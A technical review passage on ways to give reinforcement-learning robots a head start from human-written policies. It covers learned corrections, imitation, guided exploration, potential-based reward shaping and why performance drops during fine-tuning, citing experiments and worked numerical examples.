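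Both limits need tuning. In a cube-stacking task, values of $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.1 eventually gave similar results. A larger $\alpha$ can slow learning, but one that is too small prevents the network from fixing the original policy's mistakes. In the plug example, for instance, a correction of at most half a millimetre would still leave the plug half a millimetre off. Raising $\varepsilon$ too quickly can make learning fail completely.

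A correction can also depend on details of the simulator in which it was trained. Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues (2021) trained corrections in simulation for a competition with a three-fingered robot, as described in *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*. They held the correction at zero for the first million steps while the critic learned. When the task was to lift a cube to a fixed point, the correction for a basic controller cut the average penalty in simulation from 532 to 123. On the real robot, where penalties are not comparable with those in simulation, it raised the average from about 28,800 to 36,400. With a better controller that planned its movements, the correction reduced the real robot's average penalty from about 13,600 to 7,200. Each average comes from only ten attempts and the results vary widely, but they suggest that a correction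 still needs a sound controller.

### Corrections with a person's help

In September 2026, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, combined learned corrections with human help on a real arm. The starting policy came from 20 demonstrations and then stayed fixed. During practice, an operator took over whenever the robot seemed about to fail. If the starting policy commanded a move of 2 millimetres to the left and the operator moved 5 millimetres, the network learned that the correction should have been 3:

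$$f^{*}(s) = a_{\text{human}} - \pi_{\text{base}}(s)$$

The system also subtracted a small penalty from the rewards for the three actions before each of an attempt's first two interventions, since those actions probably helped cause the problem.

The table shows success rates after 20 minutes of practice on the easy peg and 45 minutes on the other tasks. The last column is for ResFiT, an earlier method that learns corrections without human help:

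| Task | Fixed policy, 20 demonstrations | The same policy with Res-HIL | Fixed policy, 100 demonstrations | ResFiT, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg (easy) | 36% | 100% | 84% | 4% |
| Insert a peg (hard) | 28% | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Fit a ventilation lid | 44% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 88% | 80% | 0% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 100% | 92% | 0% |

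Without human help, the correction ResFiT learned turned a policy that succeeded 84% of the time into one that almost always failed. More practice might have fixed this, since the block-insertion robot needed three hours of it. But a correction learned in less than an hour on the robot is unlikely to help by itself.

Starting the correction at zero halved the learning time on the easy peg task but wasn't essential. When Iavorskaia and colleagues started it at random values, the robot still reached 100%, in 16 minutes instead of 8. Without direct training on the operator's actions, it reached only 20% in half an hour. Most of the improvement therefore depended on a person who could show the right movement at the right time, which is a demonstration rather than a specification.

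### Copying the specification, then improving the copy

A developer can also run the specified policy, record what it does, and train a network to copy it. The network can then improve by reinforcement learning in the usual way. For a record of $N$ states and actions, behaviour cloning minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad a_i = \pi_{\text{spec}}(s_i)$$

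If the rules always send the taxi to the village in heavy traffic and the untrained network does so with probability 0.5, that state adds 0.69 to the loss. This falls to 0.01 when the network's probability reaches 0.99.

A network that copies the rules too closely has trouble improving on them. If it gives the rules' choice a probability of 0.99, the taxi tries the city about once in 100 visits to this state. At 0.9999, the taxi tries the city about once in 10,000 visits, so it may never discover that the city has become the better choice. LOKI, the 2018 method that Silva and Gombolay used for comparison, imitates for only a small, random number of rounds before switching to a policy-gradient method.

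The copy also has to handle states that the specified policy never visited. The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem by letting the learner act while the teacher labels each state the learner reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The learner trains on these labels and acts again. DAgger suits policy specification because a written specification can label any state immediately, whereas labelling thousands of states is tedious for a person.

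Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used DAgger to prepare a robot that helps people find objects at home by talking with them, pointing and opening drawers. The teacher's actions came from recordings of nursing students helping elderly people, and a simulated user stood in for the person during training. They ran DAgger for 25 practice conversations but kept the network as it was after the tenth, because after that it began to overfit the small set of recordings. They then trained the network further with Q-learning.

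A network that began with random weights did not reach the starting performance of the network prepared by imitation, even after 10,000 practice conversations. The final system succeeded in 96% of 75 trials with 12 adults, compared with 86% for an earlier robot with a hand-written policy, but the new robot also made far fewer serious errors in recognising speech. In choice of action alone, the two policies were almost equal, at 97.8% and 96.9% correct. The experiment shows that imitation can make reinforcement learning practical here, but not that the resulting policy is clearly better than one an engineer can write.

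A program's recordings may also be too uniform. Brys and Taylor's tutorial *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a 2002 experiment in which Smart and Kaelbling trained a mobile robot in two phases. The robot first learned a value function from recorded driving, then drove itself and continued to learn. For the task of following a corridor, the recorded driving came from either a simple program or a person with a joystick. The robot learned faster from the person, whose driving was more varied. A developer who records a program could add variety by starting it from unusual positions or occasionally replacing its action with a random one.

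The same robot also learned to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle, which took about two hours, including the recorded driving. In a simulation without the first phase or any obstacle, a robot that started 3 metres from the target and moved at random reached it within a week in only 19% of runs.

Copying handles continuous actions, but simple methods can fail when the specification allows more than one good action. If a program steers 30 degrees left around a tree half the time and 30 degrees right the other half, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will learn to drive straight into the tree. Newer imitation methods can represent both choices, but Yuan and colleagues found them hard to improve by reinforcement learning. Some include steps without a gradient, and others require the correct action, which can't be determined from a reward. In the team's experiments,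 continuing to train the copy generally worked poorly, but adding a limited correction worked much better.

### Taking over partway through an attempt

The specified policy can also help the robot explore, while a separate network learns to do the task. In Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, which Uchendu and colleagues introduced in 2022, a guide policy controls the first $h$ steps of every attempt and the learner controls the rest:

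$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{spec}}(s_t) & t < h \\ \pi_\theta(s_t) & t \ge h \end{cases}$$

At first, the guide brings the robot close to the goal, so the learner has little left to do. As the learner improves, $h$ shrinks until the learner controls the whole attempt.

A guide can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to learn a task. A robot choosing at random among four options needs about a million attempts to make ten correct choices in a row. If a guide makes the first nine choices correctly, the learner needs about four attempts to find the last one. The guide then makes only the first eight choices, and the learner needs about four more attempts to find the ninth. Learning all ten this way takes about 4 × 10 = 40 attempts. With random exploration, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task, but with a suitable guide it grows much more slowly.

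The guide does not have to succeed every time. If it reaches a useful handover point in one attempt out of five, the total rises from 40 to about 200. But it must pass through states from which success is possible. A guide that always walks to the wrong door provides no useful place to take over. The calculation also assumes that the learner remembers each step it finds, which a neural network may not do.

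Yuan and colleagues tested Jump-Start against their own method. Jump-Start did better than the other existing methods they tried, but beat the starting policy in only about half the cases. It also lost the starting policy's smooth movements, because the learner builds a new policy.

The guide can also take turns throughout the attempt. Silver and colleagues tried this to find out why their corrections worked. They trained an ordinary network from scratch but let the controller choose some of the actions during practice. In the basic pushing task, this was almost as good as learning a correction, so most of the benefit there came from better exploration. In the hook task with noisy sensors, the controller usually drops the hook, so it was a poor guide, and the network only began to succeed after 5 million steps. Learning small changes to the same controller's actions still worked well, quickly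 reaching 80% success.

### The same four rules, used three ways

A 2011 paper by Taylor, Suay and Chernova compares three ways of using one policy in keepaway, the simulated soccer exercise that Kuhlmann and colleagues used. Brys and Taylor's tutorial includes the results. A person played for less than three minutes, and a program summarised the play as four rules. The researchers then added a bonus to the value of the recommended action, gave the learner an extra action that meant "do what the rules recommend", or let the rules choose some actions during practice, less and less often.

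| Use of the rules | Training time to keep the ball for 14 seconds | Final time with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 hours | 14.3 seconds |
| Bonus for the recommended action | 10.1 hours | 15.1 seconds |
| Extra action | 8.6 hours | 16.0 seconds |
| Guided exploration | 7.9 hours | 15.2 seconds |

Guided exploration was the fastest method to reach 14 seconds, although only the bonus improved play at the very beginning. The researchers chose guided exploration for their later experiments partly because other methods sometimes started well and then failed to improve much. They suspected that the learner had become stuck with a mediocre strategy, which is less likely if the influence of the rules fades. All the trained players did better than the person whose play produced the rules.

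### Advice that cannot mislead forever

A person may only be able to give partial advice, such as "get the key, then go to the door, and avoid the nails". *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2017) lets people write such advice in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms like "always" and "eventually". The language can describe the order in which things should happen without naming an action for every state.

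Their learner is based on R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of what each action does in each state. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not tried earns the maximum reward, so it keeps planning routes to untried actions. The modified version chooses among the untried actions by estimating how many steps each would leave before the next part of the advice is complete. In a grid world, this estimate is:

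$$h(s,a) = |x_{\text{robot}} - x_{\text{key}}| + |y_{\text{robot}} - y_{\text{key}}| + \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is −1 if the action points towards the key and 1 otherwise. If the key is three squares to the right, moving right scores 2 and moving left scores 4, so the robot tries moving right first. It also postpones actions that seem likely to break the advice, such as stepping on a nail.

Bad advice changes only the order in which the robot explores. However misleading the advice is, the robot eventually tries every action within reach, which completes its model. It can then calculate the best policy without using the advice. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that this policy is optimal if every action has a predictable effect, and close to optimal otherwise.

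Good advice made a large difference on random maps with four rooms, where the robot had to find keys, open doors and avoid deadly holes. Without advice, it never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to collect keys and go to doors was not enough, because the robot kept falling into holes. Adding advice to avoid nails and holes worked much better.

Advice can also slow the search for the best policy. In a single large room, a robot advised to fetch the key found a reasonable policy quickly, but took longer to find the best one than a robot without advice. The advised robot had walked towards the key instead of systematically exploring nearby squares.

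The guarantee is less useful for a physical robot. It relies on the robot eventually trying everything it can reach, including the holes, and few owners would accept that. It also applies only to a finite number of states, and a robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, so it could never try them all.

### Turning the specification into extra reward

Advice can also be given through the reward, most obviously by adding a bonus when the robot does as the person suggested. The robot may then learn to collect the bonus without completing its task. If the taxi earns an extra point whenever it arrives in the village, it can keep driving in and out without delivering anyone.

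Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives each state a number called its potential, $\Phi(s)$, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the village has potential 1 and everywhere else has potential 0. Ignoring discounting, the taxi gains 1 when it enters the village and loses 1 when it leaves, so driving in circles earns nothing. With discounting, the extra rewards over a whole run also cancel, apart from the potentials at the two ends:

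$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has potential 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the taxi does, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the developer knows more about the task.

### Why the extra reward is the same as a head start

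Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning program gains nothing from these rewards that it could not get from different starting values. Imagine two learners. One starts with values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the extra reward $F$. The other receives no extra reward but starts with higher values:

$$Q'_0(s,a) = Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

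Now give both learners the same experience: action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $r$ and leads to $s'$. Q-learning changes each value in proportion to its temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and what the learner has just found out. For the learner with extra rewards, the error is:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

For the learner with higher starting values, it is:

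$$\delta' = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\bigr]$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, it can move outside the maximum. The second expression then becomes identical to the first, so $\delta' = \delta$. Both learners change their values by the same amount, so the difference between those values remains $\Phi(s)$. The same argument applies to every later experience.

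For example, let the airport have potential 0.5 and the village 0.8, with no discounting and $Q_0$ equal to 0 everywhere. The taxi drives from the airport to the village and earns no ordinary reward. The first learner receives an extra reward of 0.3, so its error is 0.3. The second learner predicts 0.5 at the airport and 0.8 at the village, so its error is also 0.3.

The learners also behave identically, as long as they choose actions by comparing values within a state, because adding the same number to every action's value doesn't change the comparison. The most common methods choose actions this way: always taking the action with the highest value, doing so with occasional random actions, and using a softmax.

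*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. In particular, the proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A developer cannot set a neural network's outputs one by one, but can add $\Phi(s)$ to them. The errors are then still equal, by the same algebra.

The equivalence also means that a badly chosen potential can cause the same problems as bad starting values. If the values start too low, the first action that earns anything looks better than all the untried ones, and the learner may take exponentially long to find the goal. If they start too high, each action at first turns out worse than its estimate, so the learner keeps trying others. Wiewiora notes that in predictable environments, high starting values make the search time polynomial.

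A robot can learn slowly even with a perfect potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the case in which $\Phi$ is the true value of each state under the best policy. The best action then has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. If all the estimates start at 0, each untried action looks as good as the best one, so the robot has to try them all. Starting the estimates slightly below 0 fixes this, because the best action has the highest estimate as soon as the robot tries it.

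### Advice about actions

With a potential over states, a person can say that the village is a good place to be, but can't give a rule about which action to take, such as "if traffic is heavy, go to the village". At the airport, the potential raises the starting values of going to the village and going to the city by the same amount, so the taxi has no reason to prefer either until it has tried them and learned where they lead.

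Advice about actions needs a potential for each pair of state and action, an extension that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed. The extra reward becomes:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

Brys and Taylor explain that this formula can give the taxi a negative extra reward for doing what the person recommended. Suppose the potential is 1 for going to the village in heavy traffic and 0 for everything else. When the taxi follows the advice, it moves from a pair with potential 1 to a pair with potential 0, so it receives an extra reward of −1.

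Over a whole run, the extra rewards now cancel to leave $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the first action. The more the advice favours an action, the more its learned value falls, so the learner has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back whenever it compares actions. It is simpler to skip the extra rewards and start the values at $\Phi(s,a)$, so that the recommended action looks best from the beginning.

Another solution, which Brys and Taylor attribute to a 2015 paper by Harutyunyan and colleagues, lets the developer write an ordinary bonus $R^{\dagger}$ for following the advice. A second value function learns a potential that makes $F$ approximately equal to this bonus. Setting $F = R^{\dagger}$ and rearranging gives:

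$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\dagger} + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

This has the form of a value function for the reward $-R^{\dagger}$, so the usual learning methods can estimate it while the robot practises.

The person or the developer must also decide how large to make the advice relative to the task's own reward. Suppose the advice recommends an action worth 0 when another action is worth 0.1. If each attempt removes a tenth of the error, a starting value of 1 for the recommended action falls below 0.1 after 22 attempts, and a starting value of 10 after 44. A simulator can easily run that many attempts, but they are needed in every state where the advice is wrong. Brys and Taylor describe finding a good scale as shaping's hidden tuning problem, because many papers leave out the practice used to find it.

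### Comparison with direct encoding

These methods suit different specifications and different robots. The table compares them with writing the rules into the network itself:

| Method | What the person or developer supplies | Continuous actions | Camera input | What people can still read after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding | Rules with checks on named features | Only in fixed steps | Only with detectors for those features | The trained tree, after discretisation |
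| Learned correction | A controller that runs during training and afterwards | Yes | Yes, for the correction | The controller, but not the correction |
| Copying, then improving | A policy that can run long enough to record | Yes | Yes, for the copy | The original policy only |
| Guided exploration | A policy that reaches useful states, or partial advice | Yes for Jump-Start, no for R-MAX | Yes for Jump-Start, no for R-MAX | The original policy or advice only |
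| Extra reward or starting values | Scores for states or actions, on a suitable scale | Yes for states, harder for actions | Yes, if the scores are available in training | The scores only |

The choice between a learned correction and a copy can depend on which sensors are available after training. A learned correction requires the original controller to keep running, so every measurement that controller uses must remain available. Copying removes this requirement. In a simulator, the specified policy can read the exact position of a cup while the network learns to choose the same action from a camera image, so the robot can later work without the exact position. A copy can also replace a program that takes too long to plan each move.

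If the person wants to read the final policy, direct encoding is the best choice, since the other methods all leave the learned part in an ordinary network. If the task involves delicate contact and someone can write a controller that nearly works, a limited correction has the strongest evidence. With $\alpha$ set to 5 millimetres, no single command can differ from the controller's by more than that along any axis. Small differences can still accumulate over many steps and take the robot somewhere the controller would never have gone.

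## Why a good starting policy can get worse when training begins

A robot that starts with a working policy often performs worse soon after reinforcement learning begins. The drop may be brief, or it may erase the head start that the specification provided. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system. The existing controls probably waste energy, but they keep the rooms comfortable. A learning program might eventually do better, but the hospital cannot let its patients get cold while the program trains.

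They measure the drop by comparing the starting performance, $p_0$, with the worst performance during training:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0}$$

A robot whose success rate $p$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 has a drop of −0.75, or 75%. Each $p$ should be an average over several runs. Otherwise, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would soon fail a run and seem to have dropped by 100%, even if its policy had not changed.

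*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in 24 simulated runs, the median run took 12,000 steps to regain its original performance after the drop, and every run had recovered by 38,000. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 12,000 steps is 20 minutes and 38,000 is about an hour. The paper suggests keeping the original policy as a fallback during this period.

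Performance can drop because the critic misjudges the starting policy, because the robot explores unfamiliar situations, or because the network forgets skills it needs only later in the task. Most research on these causes starts from policies that a network learned from recorded data, not from policies a person specified. The difference matters because recorded data can also train a critic, which rules alone cannot do.

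### When the critic underrates the starting policy

Suppose the specified action is worth 0.8, but the critic rates it at only 0.1. It rates a poor alternative, which is really worth 0.2, at 0.05. The robot usually takes the action with the higher rating, and each update moves a rating halfway to the reward that the robot receives:

| What the robot does | Rating of the specified action | Rating of the alternative | Preferred action afterwards |
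|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.05 | Specified |
| Tries the alternative and earns 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.125 | Alternative |
| Repeats the alternative and earns 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Alternative |
| Happens to try the specified action and earns 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.16 | Specified |

The robot abandons a good action for a bad one because the bad one earned more reward than the critic had predicted for either. In this example, trying the good action once by chance is enough to correct the mistake, but in a long task the robot may have to get dozens of actions right before it sees the higher reward again.

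*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a critic that rates actions on a fixed set of recordings before the robot practises. One method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the ratings of actions missing from the recordings so that the robot does not trust them. But CQL can push the ratings far below any reward the robot would really earn. When a simulated arm began to practise picking up and placing objects, the ratings jumped and performance fell. Performance recovered as the ratings approached their true scale.

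Their remedy, Cal-QL, limits how far training can lower the ratings. It uses the value $V^{\mu}(s)$, the reward that the policy behind the recordings went on to earn from state $s$. CQL includes a penalty that grows with $Q(s,a)$, and Cal-QL replaces $Q(s,a)$ in that penalty with:

$$\max\bigl(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\bigr)$$

Once a rating falls below $V^{\mu}(s)$, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty. If the recorded behaviour earned 0.5, the specified action should keep a rating of about 0.5 or more, and an alternative that returns 0.2 can't end up rated above it. An alternative that returns 0.6 still could, so the remedy limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it.

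Across 11 simulated tasks, practice raised the average score from 44 to 90 out of 100 with Cal-QL, and from 42 to 71 with CQL. The most relevant test for written policies used recordings of a scripted controller that steered a four-legged robot through a maze from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Performance dropped when practice began with CQL and never recovered, but did not drop with Cal-QL. The two methods did about equally well when the recordings were more varied. Programs tend to produce recordings with little variety, so developers who train a critic on a written policy's behaviour can expect this problem.

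### Starting with no critic, or the wrong one

A developer who has only a person's rules may start with a random critic. Yuan and colleagues show that this can quickly ruin a working policy. Their simulated arm could pick up a red cube and stack it on a green one. After 100 updates with a random critic, it could still grasp the cube but not place it precisely, and after 200 it struggled even to grasp it. The arm then stopped earning rewards, so it had no way to relearn these skills.

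Training a critic on successful demonstrations barely helped, because without recordings of failure it had little basis for telling good actions from bad ones. A specified policy has an advantage over demonstrations because developers can run it as often as they like and record its failures too.

Another option is to train the critic for a while before changing the policy, as Silver and colleagues did with their learned corrections. When Yuan and colleagues tried this, the algorithm's automatic setting for how much to reward randomness grew out of control. They then held the setting fixed while the critic trained, but three of six runs still became unstable once the setting could adjust again.

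Even a well-trained critic may help little. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared a pretrained critic with a randomly initialised one on six simulated arm tasks, using the same starting policy for both. The pretrained critic gave little or no benefit, and it slowed learning on several tasks.

A pretrained critic learns how well the starting policy does after each action, but training requires an estimate of how well an improved policy would do. For example, if the starting policy always drops a cup held by the handle, the critic will rate grasping the handle as worthless, even if the robot could soon learn to hold it securely.

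This result seems to conflict with the stacking experiment, where a random critic was disastrous, probably because Dong and colleagues used an algorithm that limits the damage a bad critic can do. The algorithm keeps training the main policy by imitation, adds only small learned edits to its actions, and uses the critic to choose among the original and edited versions. A bad critic can therefore select a poor edit without changing the whole policy.

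### Collecting experience before changing anything

In the table above, the robot would not have switched if it had taken the specified action first. One trial would have raised that action's rating to 0.45, well above anything the alternative could earn. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea. In its method, WSRL, the robot runs its starting policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the results before it starts updating the policy and critic.

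WSRL is designed for developers who discard the original recordings after pretraining. Without those recordings, the success rates of CQL and another offline method fell to nearly zero on a simulated kitchen task and did not recover. Even Cal-QL got worse at first and then struggled to exceed its starting performance.

The critic's errors can spread because it uses its own predictions as targets. Suppose it correctly rates an action at 0.8, but rates everything the robot can do next at 0.1. If the action earns no immediate reward, the update pulls its rating towards 0.1. That lower rating then becomes part of the target for the action before it, and so on back through the task. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. The 5,000 steps of ordinary behaviour help correct the ratings before the policy starts to depend on them.

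With WSRL, performance still drops early in training, but the robot recovers quickly. On a real arm, a pretrained policy inserted a block with pegs into its frame in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of data collection and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A method that used the same recordings but started with an untrained policy still had no successes after 50 minutes.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists this kind of data collection as a way to stop early updates from overwriting useful behaviour. It suits a specified policy well, since the policy can run before any training. But the data cover only what happens when the robot follows the specification, so the critic still has little data on other actions.

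### Exploring situations the critic has never seen

The critic can also cause a drop by rating something too highly. Wang and colleagues give a small example of this, though the numbers used here are not theirs. At a junction, the critic correctly rates the specified turn at its true value of 0.8. The other turn is rated 0.7 and leads to a corridor that is missing from the recordings. By chance, the untrained part of the critic rates the corridor at 1.

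While exploring, the robot enters the corridor once. The update raises the rating of that turn from 0.7 to 0.85, halfway to 1. The robot now prefers the corridor, although it has earned no reward there. It will keep returning until enough poor runs bring the rating back below 0.8.

Wang and colleagues tested how often such drops occur by training simulated running robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages exploration. In two of three tasks, every starting policy fell to nearly random performance before recovering. In the third, better starting policies fell further. After 10,000 updates, SAC had shifted towards actions that the original critic rated highly but the starting policy avoided. This fits the explanation in the example.

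More cautious algorithms, which stay close to the recorded actions, largely prevented the drop but often learned much more slowly than SAC. Slower learning is acceptable when the starting policy is nearly perfect. But a novice's description is more likely to produce a mediocre policy, and an overly cautious algorithm would preserve its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues adapted Jump-Start, which gradually hands over control from a guide policy to a learner, to try to combine safety and speed. The original method hands over more steps when recent results pass a threshold, but the right threshold depends on how good the guide is. Their version, Automatic Jump Start, instead uses stored experience to estimate how well the combined policy would perform.

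The method's final improvement was similar to SAC's, but its performance dropped much less along the way. The learner took over more quickly when the guide was weaker. With a nearly optimal guide, the learner's share levelled off below 100 of the 1,000 steps in each attempt. This behaviour would suit a developer who doesn't know how good their specification is, although the method also needs recordings to train the estimator.

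### Forgetting skills that come later in the task

A robot may lose a skill because it isn't using it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into situations close to the start and situations far from it. While the robot practises the early situations, updates to shared parameters can spoil its behaviour in the later ones, and it may have to relearn that behaviour when it reaches them.

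They show this with a policy that has only two parameters. A robot must walk right to fetch an apple, then walk left to bring it home. Its only input, $o$, is −1 on the way out and 1 on the way back, and its probability of moving right is:

$$\pi(\text{right} \mid o) = \sigma(wo + b)$$

Suppose training on the return trip produced $w = 0$ and $b = -3$. The robot moves right only 5% of the time, which is good for going home but bad for fetching the apple. Practice on the outward trip raises $b$. When $b$ reaches 3, the robot moves right 95% of the time on both trips, so it has forgotten how to go home. With $w = -3$ and $b = 0$, it would have handled both trips correctly from the beginning. The damage therefore depends on whether the parameters distinguish the two trips. In the experiments, the damage also grew with the distance to the apple, because the robot practised for longer before it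 reached the return trip.

The same thing happened in larger tasks. A simulated arm had to hammer a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall, and push another object around a wall. Its starting policy could do only the last two. While practising the first two, it lost the ability to do the last two, and overall it did no better than an arm learning from scratch. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an AI player took about 20 million steps to learn to reach the seventh room, and by then it had lost much of its skill in that room.

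The third experiment is closer to policy specification. Its starting policy was a neural network trained to copy AutoAscend, a hand-written program for the dungeon game NetHack. The copy scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, and it did not recover. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the score rose to more than 10,000.

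One version of this penalty uses a stored set of states, $B$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. If $\pi_0$ moves left with probability 0.95 and $\pi_\theta$ with probability 0.5, the penalty in that state is 0.49. The penalty is 0 if the probabilities match.

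With this version, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. Another version applies the penalty to states that the robot or player currently visits. It worked best for NetHack's overall score but failed on the arm task, because it made the robot imitate a policy that could not do the early stages. It also preserved skill poorly at NetHack's box-pushing puzzles, which the player did not reach early in training.

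Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that a network quickly lost what it had learned beforehand if the original data was discarded and it kept cloning stored states and actions from the robot's own recent behaviour. The robot then tried a narrower range of actions, which gave the critic less to learn from. Freezing a copy of the original behaviour worked much better. A written policy is easy to freeze because the developer can keep the program and run it in any state.

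A penalty for changing the starting policy can also preserve its mistakes, as Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge. If a person's rule sends the robot to the wrong door, the penalty will keep pushing the robot back toward that door. The developer would have to weaken the penalty over time or apply it only where the rule seems reliable.

A differentiable decision tree might forget less than an ordinary network. The update to each leaf is proportional to the probability of the path to it, so practice in heavy traffic should barely change a leaf for light traffic. But soft checks give even the wrong paths some probability, and changing a check near the top changes the probability of reaching every leaf below it. Neither Silva and Gombolay nor Tambwekar and colleagues report having tested whether these trees forget less.

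### What happened with written policies

Kadkol and Wong provide more direct evidence because their starting policies were RLang programs, most of them written by a language model. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and compared two ways of preparing it.

One method runs the program many times, keeps only the successful attempts, and uses them to teach the network action values before it begins to practise. This improved early learning on four grid-world tasks compared with an unprepared network, especially on the three that involved objects.

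The other method, value warm start, teaches the network which situations are promising without recommending an action:

1. Run the program for 200 attempts and keep them all, including failures.
2. Train a network to copy the program's actions from the robot's limited view.
3. Run this copy for another 200 attempts without changing it.
4. Train a critic to predict the total future reward from each view.
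5. Give every action in that view the same starting value, so that $Q(o,a) = V(o)$.

Here $o$ is what the robot sees. Value warm start gives the same kind of head start as a potential over states.

With both methods, the program continues to guide exploration. At first, a quarter of the robot's actions come from the program, a quarter are random, and half are those with the highest estimated value. The shares of programmed and random actions then shrink to 2.5% each.

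To test the effect of bad advice, Kadkol and Wong used a task with eight sub-skills: find the key, pick it up, go to the door, unlock it, go to a suitable place to drop the key, drop it, find the box, and pick up the box. They started with a program that performed all eight correctly. They then replaced one or two sub-skills with random actions, choosing from the first four and "find the box". This gave five programs with one fault and ten with two.

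Learning from the advised actions caused rewards to drop sharply early in training. In most versions, rewards started high, fell to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps, and then recovered only partly. Versions with one fault reached about 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps, while the version with faults in both picking up the key and finding the box reached only about 0.2.

Value warm start avoided the collapse. The table gives approximate rewards for four of the five programs with one fault:

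| Sub-skill replaced with random actions | Reward of the program alone | Progress with value warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | 0.88 | About 0.9 after 0.5 million steps |
| Pick up the key | 0.88 | About 0.9 after 0.5 million steps |
| Go to the door | 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Find the box | 0.2 | Similar only near the end of training |

With two faults, most versions reached a high reward within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest version, which combined random movement to the door with random movement to the box, levelled off at about 0.6. A network without any advice stayed near zero.

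Finding the box was probably the hardest skill to replace because random actions rarely lead to it. A robot standing at the door will soon unlock it by chance, but may wander for a long time before reaching a box in the next room. It also can't practise this skill until it has completed the earlier steps.

### How to interpret the collapse

Kadkol and Wong suggest that training overwrote the copied behaviour before the robot had learned to make up for the missing sub-skill. But the network's performance also collapsed when it learned from the program with random door-unlocking, which was almost intact and earned 0.88 on its own. The quality of the advice therefore can't fully explain the drop.

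Missing information may have contributed. The programs in this test could use the full state of the grid, including objects outside the robot's view, but the network received only a small patch. In a separate test, Kadkol and Wong wrote programs by hand that used only the robot's view, and trained networks with the same action-based method. With the two better programs, rewards started at 0.3 to 0.4 and improved steadily. With the worst program, they levelled off near 0.1. Learning from advised actions therefore does not always cause a collapse, and it may be safer when the program and the network receive the same information.

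Value warm start avoids the collapse partly by giving up the head start in performance. Performance starts near zero because the network is not yet biased towards any action. For the two nearly intact programs, the robot needed half a million steps to match the program's performance. On a physical robot, the developer might prefer to let the program act at first while the network learns in the background.

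The two methods differ in their data and training targets as well as their treatment of actions. Value warm start includes failed attempts and trains on complete returns, while the action-based method discards failures and relies partly on its own predictions. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The curves average only five training runs, and the task takes place in a grid world, not on a robot. Kadkol and Wong propose robot manipulation as a next step.

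### When the starting policy is too confident

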